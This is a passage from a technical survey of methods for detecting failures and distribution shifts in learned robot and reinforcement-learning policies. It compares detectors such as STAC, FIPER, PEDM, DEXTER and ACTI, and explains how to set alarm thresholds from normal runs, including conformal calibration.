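With a threshold of 1, the alarm comes at the fourth comparison. The policy's initial indecision adds nothing to the score, and switching back and forth soon raises it sharply. But the second comparison adds 0.37 even though the policy has only made a sensible choice. Römer and colleagues criticise STAC for this tendency to treat the moment of choosing as uncertainty.

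Agia and colleagues tested STAC in simulation and on a real robot, and set its threshold from successful runs. In one simulated task, two mobile robots had to close a box. The policy succeeded in 91 percent of episodes with familiar boxes and in 41 percent with boxes of new sizes. With the new sizes, the best version of STAC caught 99 percent of the failed episodes and raised false alarms in 7 percent of the successful ones. Three detectors that flagged unusual camera images caught every failed episode but also raised an alarm in every successful one.

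In a task where the policy pushes a T-shaped block into place from various directions, STAC was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed episodes with an alarm and the share of successful episodes without one. The variance of the planned actions did worse because plans differed widely in both successful and failed episodes.

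The evidence that inconsistency leads to failure is still empirical. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, which describes the method again in 2026, presents the link as its central hypothesis. The running total also makes the results harder to interpret, because it can only grow. Römer and colleagues found that such totals worked much better on tasks where failed episodes last longer than successful ones. They conclude that the totals detect failures mainly because failed episodes run longer, so the alarms come late.

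### Combining novelty with scattered plans

FIPER, a detector by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only when two scores are both high. It uses a sum over recent steps instead of the running total, and it needs a policy that can generate many plans for one observation.

The first score measures how unusual the observation is. It uses two neural networks that both receive the policy's internal encoding of the observation. One has random weights and never changes. The other learns to reproduce the first one's output on successful runs. On familiar observations it does this well, and on unfamiliar ones the outputs differ. The score is the distance between them:

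> s(O) = ‖f(O) − g(O)‖

where g is the random network and f is the one that learns to imitate it.

The second score measures how scattered the planned actions are. At each replanning, FIPER draws a batch of plans. For each future step, it divides the space of possible gripper positions into small cells and counts how many plans fall into each. If p_c is the share of plans in cell c, the entropy for that step is −Σ p_c · log₂ p_c, and the score is the sum of the entropies over all planned steps.

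Entropy suits this purpose better than variance. Suppose half of 32 plans lead the gripper to one object and half to another. The plans fall into two cells, so the entropy is 1 bit, however far apart the objects are. If the 32 plans spread evenly over 16 cells, the entropy is 4 bits. The variance could be the same in both cases, although only in the second does the policy have no clear target. The score also doesn't compare successive plans, so it falls rather than rises when the policy settles on one of the two objects.

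Römer and colleagues compared the detectors on three simulated and two real tasks. One rival, logpZO, comes from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* and measures how unlikely an observation is under a model of normal ones. The table shows balanced accuracy, for which 0.50 is chance:

| Task | STAC | logpZO | FIPER's novelty score alone | FIPER's action entropy alone | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
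| Sorting blocks | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Folding a rope (real) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

In failed episodes, FIPER raised its alarm on average after 30 percent of the maximum episode length, compared with 42 percent for STAC and 35 percent for logpZO. Most of FIPER's lead over the other two comes from the action entropy, and adding the novelty score clearly improved results only on the two real tasks. Those tasks had 20 test episodes each, so a few episodes could change the ranking of the methods.

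Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results across these same tasks, which probably inflates all of the methods' scores. FIPER's figures also come from a threshold type that its false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover. With a type that the guarantee covers, average balanced accuracy was still 0.78, but the per-episode rates of detection and false alarms fell from 91 to 72 percent and from 35 to 16 percent, respectively.

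Römer and colleagues' result for STAC on the T-shaped block was 0.71, far below the 90 percent that Agia and colleagues reported, even though Römer and colleagues used Agia and colleagues' recorded runs. The two groups set the threshold and added up the score differently, so a published accuracy describes the whole detector, not just the score.

### Critic variance as a sign of changed dynamics

A value estimate depends only on the current state and action, so a change in gravity does not affect the estimates until the craft reaches unusual states. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless detects changed dynamics from the variance among an ensemble of critics, which estimate value. Its method, UARL, trains the critics to produce different estimates.

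It needs two sets of simulated data, one from the normal environment and one in which a physical property such as the robot's mass varies more widely. Each critic Q_i has a target, which is the reward it has just received plus its own discounted estimate for the next step. On the normal data, training reduces the squared error (Q_i − target)², as usual. On the altered data, it reduces a different term:

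> exp( −(Q_i − target)² / 2δ² )

This term is largest when a critic matches its target exactly, so reducing it pushes the critics away from their targets. Since they start from different random weights, they should end up with different estimates. But the term doesn't compare the critics with one another, so they could all err in the same direction and still agree.

UARL checks a policy before deployment, not at each step. Danesh and colleagues recorded ten runs of a four-legged robot, ANYmal, under an existing safe policy, and computed the critics' variance on these recordings. After they trained a new policy with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the robot's body, the variance was above the threshold. It fell below the threshold after they widened the range to 3 kg and trained further. The new policy then completed every 60-second trial on three kinds of floor, including trials with a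 3 kg load. These trials don't show that the policy rejected earlier would have failed.

Danesh and colleagues also argue mathematically that changed dynamics must be detectable. They assume that rewards change smoothly with states and actions, that transitions change smoothly with the physical parameters, and that training has made the critics agree on normal data. They then claim that the true values under the training parameters φ and the deployment parameters φ' differ by at least a fixed multiple of the distance between φ and φ'.

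The printed proof doesn't establish this, because it infers a lower bound on how much the values change from an upper bound. The claim also can't hold in general. If the reward depends only on how hard the engines fire, and the policy always fires them equally hard, stronger gravity changes the flight but none of the values.

Even a large change in the true values need not make the critics disagree. If μ is the critics' average, σ² their variance and Q' the true value under the new dynamics, their average squared error is

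> average of (Q_i − Q')² = σ² + (μ − Q')²

This equation, also from Danesh and colleagues, is correct. It implies that high variance always means a large error, but the error can also be large when the variance is low. If three critics estimate 20, 21 and 22 and the true value has dropped to −100, the average squared error is about 14,642, of which the variance is only 0.67. Danesh and colleagues accept that low variance is not enough to show that an environment is familiar, because critics may agree by coincidence in regions that training never covered.

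### Certain, consistent and wrong

For the same reason, a low value on any of these scores doesn't show that the policy is competent. For example, a policy that holds the arm still for every input has identical successive plans and zero action entropy, but it never completes the task.

Agia and colleagues tested STAC on shifts that mainly caused failures of this kind, in which the robot stalls, drifts away or confidently puts an object in the wrong place. STAC caught only 44 percent of the failed episodes, so they paired it with a vision-language model. They gave the model a video of the episode so far, a description of the task and the time remaining, and used it to assess whether the robot was making progress. The pair, called Sentinel, caught 93 percent of the failures but raised the false-alarm rate per episode by 7 percentage points.

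On a real robot pushing a chair, STAC caught 8 of 10 failures and the vision-language model caught 9. Together they caught all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successful episodes. The vision-language model works because it evaluates the outcome rather than the policy's certainty. But in 2024 GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, so Agia and colleagues used STAC to detect fast, erratic failures.

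FIPER is designed to raise an alarm only when both of its scores exceed their thresholds, so it can also miss a clear but mistaken plan, even when the observation is plainly unfamiliar. Raising an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold would catch these cases, but it interrupted most successful episodes with every type of threshold that Römer and colleagues tried.

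## Scores that compare what happened with what a model expected

Another group of scores uses a separate model, which developers fit on normal runs. These scores measure how far the latest states or transitions depart from the model's predictions or its description of normal behavior, regardless of how certain or consistent the policy is.

### States alone

The simplest models describe only which states are common. Let x be the current state, such as the lunar lander's eight numbers. The Mahalanobis distance compares x with the average normal state μ:

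> score = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose tilt and sideways speed, each measured in standard deviations from its average, have a correlation of 0.8, because a craft that leans right usually moves right. The score is 2.5 if both are 1.5, but 22.5 if the tilt is 1.5 and the speed is −1.5, although neither number is unusual by itself.

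This formula works best when the normal states form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. Kernel density estimation needs no such assumption. It places a small bump K on each of n recorded normal states x_i, and the score is low where many bumps overlap:

> score = − log( (1/n) · Σ K(x − x_i) )

The estimate gets worse as the number of dimensions grows, and it depends on how wide the bumps are. The third common choice is an autoencoder, a neural network whose first part f compresses a state into fewer numbers and whose second part g rebuilds it:

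> score = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

An autoencoder trained only on normal states should reconstruct other states poorly, but Mittag and colleagues warn that a flexible one may reconstruct some unfamiliar states well.

The Mahalanobis distance can also work on images if it is computed from the policy network's internal values. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) takes the values from the last layer before the output, groups normal states by the action the policy chose, and fits an average and a covariance matrix to each group. The score is the distance to the nearest group. If the values in each group have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a chi-squared table gives a cut-off for any desired false-alarm rate per step. For recordings with some bad readings, Zhang and colleagues offer a version that estimates each group's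 average and covariance from its most compact subset of points.

State-only scores cannot detect a fault that leaves each individual state plausible, such as a delay in the lander's observations. In Mittag and colleagues' tests with ten lander policies, the AUROC for delayed observations was 0.504 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.509 for kernel density and 0.507 for the autoencoder, all close to the 0.5 expected by chance. PEDM, the ensemble dynamics model, reached 0.733.

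A capable policy can also hide a fault by correcting for it. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, disturbed CartPole with faults such as heavier parts or a constant push on the pole. Even under severe disturbances, the policy lost only 2 percent of its reward, because it kept the cart and pole in familiar positions. A Gaussian model of the states had an AUROC of 0.39, which is below chance, while PEDM had an AUROC of 0.96. Each run begins with a short phase in which the pole is not yet steady. Such states are rare in the data, so the Gaussian model gave these normal steps higher anomaly scores than the shifted steps that came later.

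### Predicting the next state

PEDM checks whether each action had the result it would have had in training. Haider and colleagues build and run it in five steps:

1. Run the frozen policy in its training environment for 50 episodes and record each state, action and next state. Keep 5 of the episodes for setting the threshold.
2. Train five neural networks on the other 45, each on a different random resample of the data. For every number in the next state, each network learns to output a mean and a variance.
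3. At each step after deployment, give all five networks the current state and the policy's action, and draw 200 possible next states from each network.
4. Observe the actual next state, and compute the error of each of the 1,000 samples.
5. Take the smallest error as the score.

With d numbers in the state, the score is

> score = min over all samples of (1/d) · Σ (predicted_i − actual_i)²

The variances allow for randomness in the environment, and the differences between the five networks allow for a lack of data. Because the score uses the smallest error, one correct prediction is enough for a transition to count as normal. If a ball can bounce left or right, about half the samples will be wrong after any normal bounce, so their average error will be high. Haider and colleagues also tried the largest, mean and median error, and the smallest worked best. With enough samples, one would land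 close to any outcome, even an abnormal one, but 200 per network did not cause this problem in their tests.

The networks need the action the policy commanded. If the lander's main engine jams and fires when the policy commands the left one, the predicted and actual movements differ immediately. If the log instead recorded the engine that actually fired, the transition would look normal and the error would stay low.

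Ensemble disagreement also uses several networks that predict the next state, but its score is the variance of their predictions and does not depend on the actual next state. Suppose three networks predict that the lander's vertical speed will be −0.49, −0.50 and −0.51 after the main engine fires. The variance is 0.00007, whatever happens next. If the engine is weak and the actual speed is −0.60, the smallest squared error is 0.0081, compared with 0 if the speed is −0.50. Disagreement can rise only later, once the fault has taken the craft into states where the networks lack data.

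Haider and colleagues compared these ways of scoring a transition under severe disturbances, using the same type of ensemble for each. Besides CartPole, they used a simulated two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) and two robot arms (Pusher and Reacher). The table shows AUROC:

| Score from the ensemble | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the predictions | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
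| Likelihood of the actual next state | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Smallest sampled error | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Variance may do badly because the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes. Likelihood does worse than sampling when the state has many dimensions, because tiny errors can make even a normal transition seem extremely unlikely.

Detectors that aren't neural networks can also benefit from using transitions. A simple detector that measures the distance to the nearest normal states had an AUROC of 0.49 on CartPole. When Haider and colleagues gave it the state, action and next state together, its AUROC rose to 0.65.

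Images contain far more numbers than these states, so some detectors predict in a compressed form. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) uses a network that keeps a running summary of the past and estimates the hidden state of the environment. The network computes one estimate from the summary alone and another from the summary and the actual image. The KL divergence between the two measures how much the image changed the estimate. The paper derives an upper bound on this divergence. If the bound is negative, the image counts as novel, because a KL divergence can't be negative.

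A score based on compressed images may rise when only the images' appearance has changed. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) uses two kinds of control to separate this effect from a mismatch between action and outcome. One changes the hue or brightness of the images. The other gives the model a wrong action but keeps the resulting image the same, so a rise in the error must come from the mismatch.

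### Windows of recent states

One-step predictions can miss a pattern that takes several steps to appear. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a sensor that develops a fault. During training, its noise is independent from one step to the next, but after the fault, an error at one step tends to persist at later ones. In their simplest test, the observation consisted only of such noise. PEDM's AUROC was 0.51 when the noise depended on the previous step and 0.50 when it depended on the step before that.

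Their own detector, DEXTER, scored 0.89 and 0.83. It treats each number in the state as a separate time series and computes 794 features from the last 10 values, including the minimum, the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between earlier and later values. It scores these features with an isolation forest, a collection of trees that split the normal data at randomly chosen values. An unusual point takes fewer splits to separate from the rest, so a shorter path through the trees gives a higher score. DEXTER fits one forest for each number in the state and averages their scores. An extension, DEXTER+C, accumulates these averages over time.

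DEXTER doesn't use actions and ignores relations between observed quantities, such as tilt and sideways speed. On CartPole, its AUROC for five severe faults in the dynamics or actions was between 0.55 and 0.71, while PEDM's was between 0.90 and 1.00. For minor versions of the same faults, DEXTER scored between 0.72 and 0.76 and beat PEDM on four of the five. DEXTER did worse on the severe version of every fault, whereas a score that measured the faults themselves should do better. Something else may therefore have contributed to its results for minor faults, such as a tendency of the score to change during an episode.

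Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, keep the isolation forests but replace the 794 features with two. The first is the mean of the last 10 values. The second measures how similar the latest value is to the other nine:

> similarity = 1.5 · exp(−d / σ²), where d = Σ (x_latest − x_i)²

A drifting reading changes the mean, and a new pattern of movement within the window changes the similarity. The parameter σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

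Training DEEDEE on 45 Pusher episodes took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. Overall, DEEDEE was no less accurate. With persistent noise in the observations of CartPole and Reacher, its average AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.81 for DEXTER and 0.62 for PEDM. When the same kind of noise affected the motion, the averages were 0.79 for DEEDEE, 0.70 for DEXTER and 0.57 for PEDM. On ordinary faults in Pusher and Reacher, DEEDEE was slightly less accurate than DEXTER. On four of the five severe faults in Reacher, it scored 0.65 to 0.72, compared with 0.95 to 0.99 for PEDM.

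Aljaafari and colleagues tuned σ on a separate set of 100 episodes, a step that DEXTER doesn't need. If that set contained shifted episodes, the comparison favours DEEDEE. They also tested each feature alone and found that neither was reliable across tasks. The similarity feature was close to chance on the ordinary faults in Reacher.

They leave open why two features that don't measure correlation over time can still detect it. A short calculation suggests a reason. Independent errors largely cancel out in an average, so the mean of 10 of them has a standard deviation only 0.32 times that of a single error. If each error has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before, the factor rises to 0.92, so the window's mean varies almost three times as much. The latest value is also closer to the earlier ones, which lowers the expected value of d from 18 to about 4 times the variance of a single error.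 Both features therefore change when errors become correlated over time, even if the size of the errors stays the same.

### A definition of an abnormal transition, and a guarantee

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, distinguish two causes of trouble. The environment may respond to actions differently from the training environment. Or the environment may be the same, but the policy has reached a state that was rare in training or whose outcomes are highly random. Their definition aims to cover both. A transition from state x₁ to state x₂ is out of distribution if

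> P( E[next state | x₁, π(x₁)] ≠ x₂ ) > δ

Here π(x₁) is the policy's action, E is the average next state under the training conditions, and δ is a tolerance. Taken literally, the definition covers nearly every transition, because a continuous state almost never equals its average exactly. If an action leads left or right with equal probability, the average lies in the middle and never occurs, so both familiar outcomes count as abnormal. Prashant and colleagues want to flag highly random transitions, but an alarm under this definition can mean that an outcome is unpredictable rather than new.

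Their detector, COTD, replaces the definition with a measurable error. It uses five conditional autoencoders trained on normal transitions. Each one compresses the next state and rebuilds it with the help of the current state, and the error is the squared difference between the rebuilt and actual next states. Unlike PEDM's networks, these receive the actual next state as an input, so they might rebuild an abnormal one too accurately and give it a low error. They don't receive the action, but the current state already determines it if the policy is deterministic.

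COTD sorts the errors of all five autoencoders on normal runs from smallest to largest and sets the threshold at the error a fraction δ of the way up the list. It raises an alarm when all five errors for a new transition reach this threshold. Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ.

The calibration runs cannot establish that by themselves, because they contain only training conditions. They measure how often normal errors reach the threshold, which is about 95 percent of the time with δ = 0.05. If shifted transitions produce errors at least as large as normal ones, at least about 95 percent of the shifted errors will also reach it, but an alarm that went off at random on 95 percent of all steps would match that rate.

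Requiring all five errors to reach the threshold reduces false alarms but can also reduce detection. Each autoencoder may miss 5 percent of the shifted transitions, and if no two miss the same transition, the detection rate per step falls to 75 percent. The guarantee depends on an assumption about shifts that nobody can check from normal data. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate also leads to a high false-alarm rate.

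Their experiments measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on δ and so doesn't test the guarantee. The results do suggest that the error is a useful score. Across four simulated tasks with changed physics or disturbed actions, COTD's AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 and was higher than PEDM's and DEXTER's on each task.

### Forward and reverse likelihoods

A large prediction error can also occur when nothing is wrong. The lander's touchdown, for example, is harder to predict than its free fall. Mittag and colleagues designed ACTI (action-conditioned transition irreversibility) to correct for this. They reasoned that a transition that is hard to predict forwards may also be hard to predict backwards, so comparing the two could cancel their shared difficulty.

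ACTI trains two small networks on 30 normal episodes. The forward network predicts how the state will change, given the current state and action. The reverse network predicts the change that leads back to the current state, given the next state and the same action. By treating the errors of each network as Gaussian, ACTI turns them into likelihoods q_f and q_r. With x for the current state, x' for the next one and a for the action, it compares them at each step t:

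> i_t = log q_f(x' | x, a) − log q_r(x | x', a)

A second set of 20 normal episodes gives the usual value μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) of this difference at each time step. ACTI measures the departure from the usual value:

> z_t = |i_t − μ(t)| / σ(t)

Suppose the difference is normally 2 at step 50, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and normally 4 at step 300, with a standard deviation of 1. A value of 4 then gives a z of 4 at step 50 and 0 at step 300. The absolute value matters because a fault can raise or lower the difference. On a simplified version of the video game Breakout, the AUROC was 0.922 with the absolute value and about 0.5 without it.

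The final score averages z_t with the 19 values before it, so a single odd step has little effect, while a persistent fault keeps raising the average.

Mittag and colleagues tested ACTI in six simulated environments, with ten policies in each. The main comparison used four kinds of shift: noisy readings, missing readings, a sudden change in the range of the readings, and stuck actuators. They then removed or added one component at a time. The table shows the effect of each component on AUROC and on detection delay, where a negative number means an earlier alarm:

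| Component | Change in AUROC | Change in delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over 20 steps | +0.040 | +4.0 |
| Correcting for the usual value at each step, instead of one overall value | +0.009 | −16.4 |
| Using the action | +0.010 | −6.4 |
| Adding the reverse network to the forward one | −0.002 | +2.2 |
| Adding a score for unusual state–action pairs | −0.001 | +4.7 |

The effects of averaging and of the per-step correction come from moderate shifts, while the other effects come from shifts of all severities. The reverse network's effect of −0.002 is not statistically significant, but the longer delay is. The idea behind ACTI thus brought no detectable benefit, and Mittag and colleagues recommend the version with only the forward network. They suggest that the per-step correction may already remove the difficulty the reverse network was meant to cancel, and that the two networks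 may make related errors because they learn from the same transitions.

ACTI's average AUROC was 0.041 higher than PEDM's, but this doesn't show that its networks predict better. As Mittag and colleagues describe it, PEDM scores each step separately and without the per-step correction. Averaging alone improved ACTI by about as much as this difference, so averaging might improve PEDM too.

Including the action helped only slightly in the main comparison, probably because the policies were nearly deterministic, so the action could already be predicted from the state. Actions matter more when observations are delayed. Delayed states still follow one another normally, so a version of ACTI without actions had an AUROC of only 0.517 on the lander. Including actions raised it to about 0.68, because the recorded actions no longer matched the movements.

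A transition model can miss cases where the policy is in unfamiliar states but each transition is still predictable. The score for unusual state–action pairs was meant to catch these cases. It didn't help in these tests, but none of the four shifts in the main comparison was designed to produce such a case.

### Data, access and computing time

Mittag and colleagues also measured how long each detector takes to fit on 30 episodes and to score a step. The times below are medians over the six environments:

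| Score | What it uses | Fitting time | Scoring time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | State | 0.003 seconds | 0.04 microseconds |
| Kernel density | State | 0.8 seconds | 38 microseconds |
| Autoencoder | State | 4.7 seconds | 0.6 microseconds |
| Ensemble disagreement | State and action | 17 seconds | 2.9 microseconds |
| PEDM | State, action and next state | 44 seconds | 222 microseconds |
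| ACTI | State, action and next state | 7.3 seconds | 1.7 microseconds |
| DEXTER | Recent states | 16 minutes | 18,400 microseconds |

PEDM is slow mainly because it draws and checks many samples, but 222 microseconds is still short for most robots. DEXTER can be too slow. A robot that chooses an action 50 times a second has 20,000 microseconds per step, and DEXTER would use nearly all of it. On Breakout, where the state is 128 numbers, DEXTER took about 117,000 microseconds per step. DEEDEE should be much faster, since it computes only two features per window.

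All of these detectors can be fitted without examples of faults, although tuning DEEDEE may require some. Most of the studies used only 30 to 50 episodes of normal data. ACTI's per-step correction needs additional episodes and runs that follow a similar timetable. If a robot works continuously or its tasks vary widely in length, there is no usual value at step 300, for example.

Most of the methods need only a log of states, plus commanded actions for the transition models, so they can monitor a policy whose internals are inaccessible. Zhang and colleagues' method is the exception, because it reads values from inside the policy network. Developers who retrain a policy should also refit its detector, since the new policy may visit different states and choose different actions even if the environment hasn't changed.

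## Setting the threshold from normal runs alone

The threshold with the lowest expected loss depends on both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. Measuring the detection rate takes shifted runs, which developers often lack. With only normal runs, developers can measure the false-alarm rate but not the detection rate, so they choose a tolerable false-alarm rate and accept whatever detection rate results.

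Setting a threshold from normal runs alone requires calibration data that was not used to fit the score. A model's errors are usually smaller on its own training data, so a threshold taken from that data would be too low for new runs. In their study of transition irreversibility, Mittag and colleagues used 30 normal episodes to fit each detector and a separate 20 to set its threshold.

### Mean, percentile and maximum

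UBOOD, the detector based on disagreement between value estimates, uses the average score on the training data plus one standard deviation:

> h = mean(U) + standard deviation(U)

Sedlmeier and colleagues offer this rule as a first solution and expect that better ones are possible. The share of normal steps above the threshold depends on how the scores are distributed. It is 15.9 percent for a Gaussian distribution and 13.5 percent for an exponential one, and it can approach 50 percent for some others. UBOOD's score is a variance, so it can't be negative and isn't Gaussian, and it probably has a long upper tail. Developers therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate on fresh normal runs.

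With a false-alarm rate of 15.9 percent per step and equal numbers of normal and shifted steps, F1 couldn't exceed 0.93 even if the detector caught every shifted step. UBOOD's best F1 on the grid task was 0.958, so either its false-alarm rate was lower or the test contained more shifted steps than normal ones.

Developers can set the threshold at a percentile of the calibration scores without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution, such as a Gaussian. For the 95th percentile, they sort the scores and choose the value that 95 percent of them fall below. About 5 percent of new normal steps should then raise an alarm. Mittag and colleagues' study used the 95th percentile for 14 of its 15 detectors. Depending on the detector, an average of 4.7 to 5.1 percent of normal steps raised an alarm.

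The strictest common rule, used by the ensemble dynamics model PEDM, sets the threshold at the largest calibration score. If the m calibration scores and a new normal score are independent and come from the same distribution, the new score is the largest with probability 1/(m + 1). The false-alarm rate therefore depends on how much calibration data the developers collected. For a Gaussian score, the largest of 100 values is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 10,000 is 3.9. Adding calibration data can only raise this threshold, and a single outlier can raise it so far that the detector becomes almost useless.

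The table compares the three rules for a Gaussian score with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

| Rule | Threshold | False-alarm rate per step | Average alarms in a normal 500-step episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean plus one standard deviation | μ + σ | 15.9% | 79 |
| 95th percentile | μ + 1.64σ | 5% | 25 |
| Largest of 1,000 independent scores | about μ + 3.2σ | 0.1% | 0.5 |

### The conformal threshold

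With few calibration scores, a percentile is a rough estimate. Conformal prediction, a rank-based statistical method, corrects for this and gives a guarantee. It assumes that the calibration scores and the new normal score are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

Let α be the highest tolerable false-alarm rate. The threshold follows in four steps:

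1. Sort the n calibration scores from smallest to largest, so that s₍₁₎ is the smallest and s₍ₙ₎ the largest.
2. Add a new normal score. By exchangeability, it is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1.
3. Suppose the threshold is s₍ₖ₎. The new score exceeds it only if its rank is k + 1 or higher. There are n + 1 − k such ranks, so the probability of a false alarm is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1).
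4. This probability is at most α if k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). The lowest suitable threshold therefore has the rank

> k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The guarantee is

> P(new normal score > s₍ₖ₎) ≤ α

It holds for any score, any distribution and any n large enough for the rank k to exist. If scores can tie, the alarm must fire only when a score is strictly above the threshold.

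Suppose developers have one score from each of 20 normal episodes and want a false-alarm rate of at most α = 5 percent. Then (n + 1)(1 − α) is 21 · 0.95 = 19.95, which rounds up to 20, so the threshold is the largest of the 20 scores. The probability of a false alarm is 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. With 20 episodes, α can't be set below 1/21, because the formula would then give a rank of 21 and there are only 20 scores. A limit of 1 percent requires at least 99 episodes, and 0.1 percent requires at least 999.

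A plain 95th percentile might instead use the 19th smallest of the 20 scores, since 19 is 95 percent of 20. A new normal score would exceed it with probability 2/21, or 9.5 percent, nearly twice the intended 5 percent. With thousands of scores, the difference is negligible.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected, so the threshold from any one set can give a higher false-alarm rate. If the threshold is the largest of 20 independent scores, the true false-alarm rate is above r whenever all 20 fall in the lower 1 − r of the distribution, which has probability (1 − r)²⁰. This probability is 36 percent for r = 5 percent and 12 percent for r = 10 percent. About one in eight teams that followed the rule correctly would have a detector that raises false alarms at more than twice the intended rate.

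Retraining the policy, changing the mix of tasks or moving the robot to a brighter room can also easily break exchangeability, because new normal scores may then follow a different distribution from the calibration scores.

### From steps to episodes

At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per step, a normal 500-step episode averages 25 alarms. If the steps were independent, the probability of an episode without any alarm would be 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or less than one in a hundred billion.

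The calculation also works in the other direction. Let p be the false-alarm rate per step and T the number of steps. With independent steps, the false-alarm rate per episode is

> 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

Setting the probability of at least one false alarm per run to 5 percent with T = 500 steps gives p ≈ 0.0001, or one false alarm in about 10,000 normal steps. For a Gaussian score, the threshold would have to rise from 1.64 to 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. A conformal threshold at this level would need almost 10,000 independent calibration scores.

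But steps within an episode aren't independent. Correlation leaves the average number of alarms at 25 but concentrates them in fewer episodes. In the extreme case, the score never changes during an episode. With a rate of 5 percent per step, one episode in 20 then has 500 alarms and the others have none, so the rate per episode is also 5 percent.

Real scores lie somewhere in between. As a rough model, suppose an episode consists of several independent blocks and the score is constant within each:

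| Independent blocks in 500 steps | False-alarm rate per episode at 5% per step | Rate per step needed for 5% per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.1% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 0.01% |

Developers can't know in advance which row applies. They could choose 0.01 percent per step to be safe, because the rate per episode can never exceed T times the rate per step, however the steps are correlated. But if the scores are strongly correlated, the resulting threshold is much higher than necessary, and the detector misses shifts that a lower threshold would catch.

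Calibrating on whole episodes avoids the problem. For each normal episode i, the developers record only its highest score:

> M_i = max(s_{i,1}, s_{i,2}, …, s_{i,T})

An episode has at least one alarm exactly when its highest score is above the threshold, so applying the conformal rule to the episode maxima M₁, …, M_n limits the false-alarm rate per episode to α. The steps within an episode can be correlated in any way, because only the episodes have to be exchangeable. Exchangeability is plausible if each episode starts from a fresh random position under the same conditions.

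Setting the threshold from each episode's maximum score takes more data, because 20 episodes of 500 steps contain 10,000 scores but only 20 maxima. New episodes also have to be about as long as the calibration episodes, since a longer episode has more chances to exceed the threshold. For a machine that runs continuously, developers have to choose a period, such as an hour, and state the false-alarm rate for that period.

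Mittag and colleagues calibrated one of their 15 detectors on episode maxima: DEXTER+C, the version of DEXTER that accumulates its score over time. They set its threshold at the 95th percentile of the maxima from 20 episodes, and 4.2 percent of normal steps still raised an alarm, hardly fewer than for the other detectors. Its alarms probably fell in far fewer episodes, though, because an accumulated score can stay high for a long time once it has passed the threshold. One long false alarm and many short ones can give the same rate per step.

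Averaging is another way to get one number per episode. Selby and Staley (2022), in *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, recorded the mean novelty score of each of 250 normal episodes of the video game Breakout and fitted a Gaussian distribution to these means. During a new episode, a smoothing filter keeps updating an estimate of that episode's mean score. The detector then computes the probability that a normal episode's mean would be at least this far from the usual one. In one example with a slightly lighter background, this probability fell below 0.5 percent after about 50 steps, and at that point another controller would take over.

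With 250 episodes, the Gaussian assumption wasn't necessary, since a conformal threshold can guarantee any rate down to 1/251, or 0.4 percent. The 0.5 percent rate also doesn't apply to the whole episode. Selby and Staley check the estimate at every step, and early estimates use few scores, so a normal episode has many chances to look abnormal.

### Thresholds that change during an episode

Normal scores may rise and fall in a similar way in every episode. For example, they may be higher when a gripper closes on an object than when the arm moves through free space. A constant threshold has to be high enough for the phase with the highest normal scores, which makes it too high for the other phases.

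FAIL-Detect, the method from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, uses a threshold that follows the usual course of the score. The calibration data are successful runs of an imitation-learned robot policy, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Split the runs at random into two sets, A and B.
2. From set A, compute the average score μ_t at each step t and a width w_t. The width can be the same at every step, or it can reflect how far the scores in set A usually stray from the average at that step.
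3. For each run j in set B, find its largest deviation above the average: D_j = max over t of (s_{j,t} − μ_t)/w_t.
4. Let c be the 95th percentile of these deviations. The threshold at step t is h_t = μ_t + c · w_t.

The paper's appendix prints the difference in step 3 the other way round, but an upper limit needs the sign given here.

FAIL-Detect also calibrates on episode maxima, one from each run in set B, but it first subtracts the score's usual value at each step. A new successful run should stay below the threshold throughout with at least 95 percent probability. Strictly, this requires the conformal rank instead of a plain percentile, which matters when set B is small. Taking a separate 95th percentile at each step would also produce a moving threshold, but it would allow false alarms on 5 percent of steps rather than in 5 percent of episodes.

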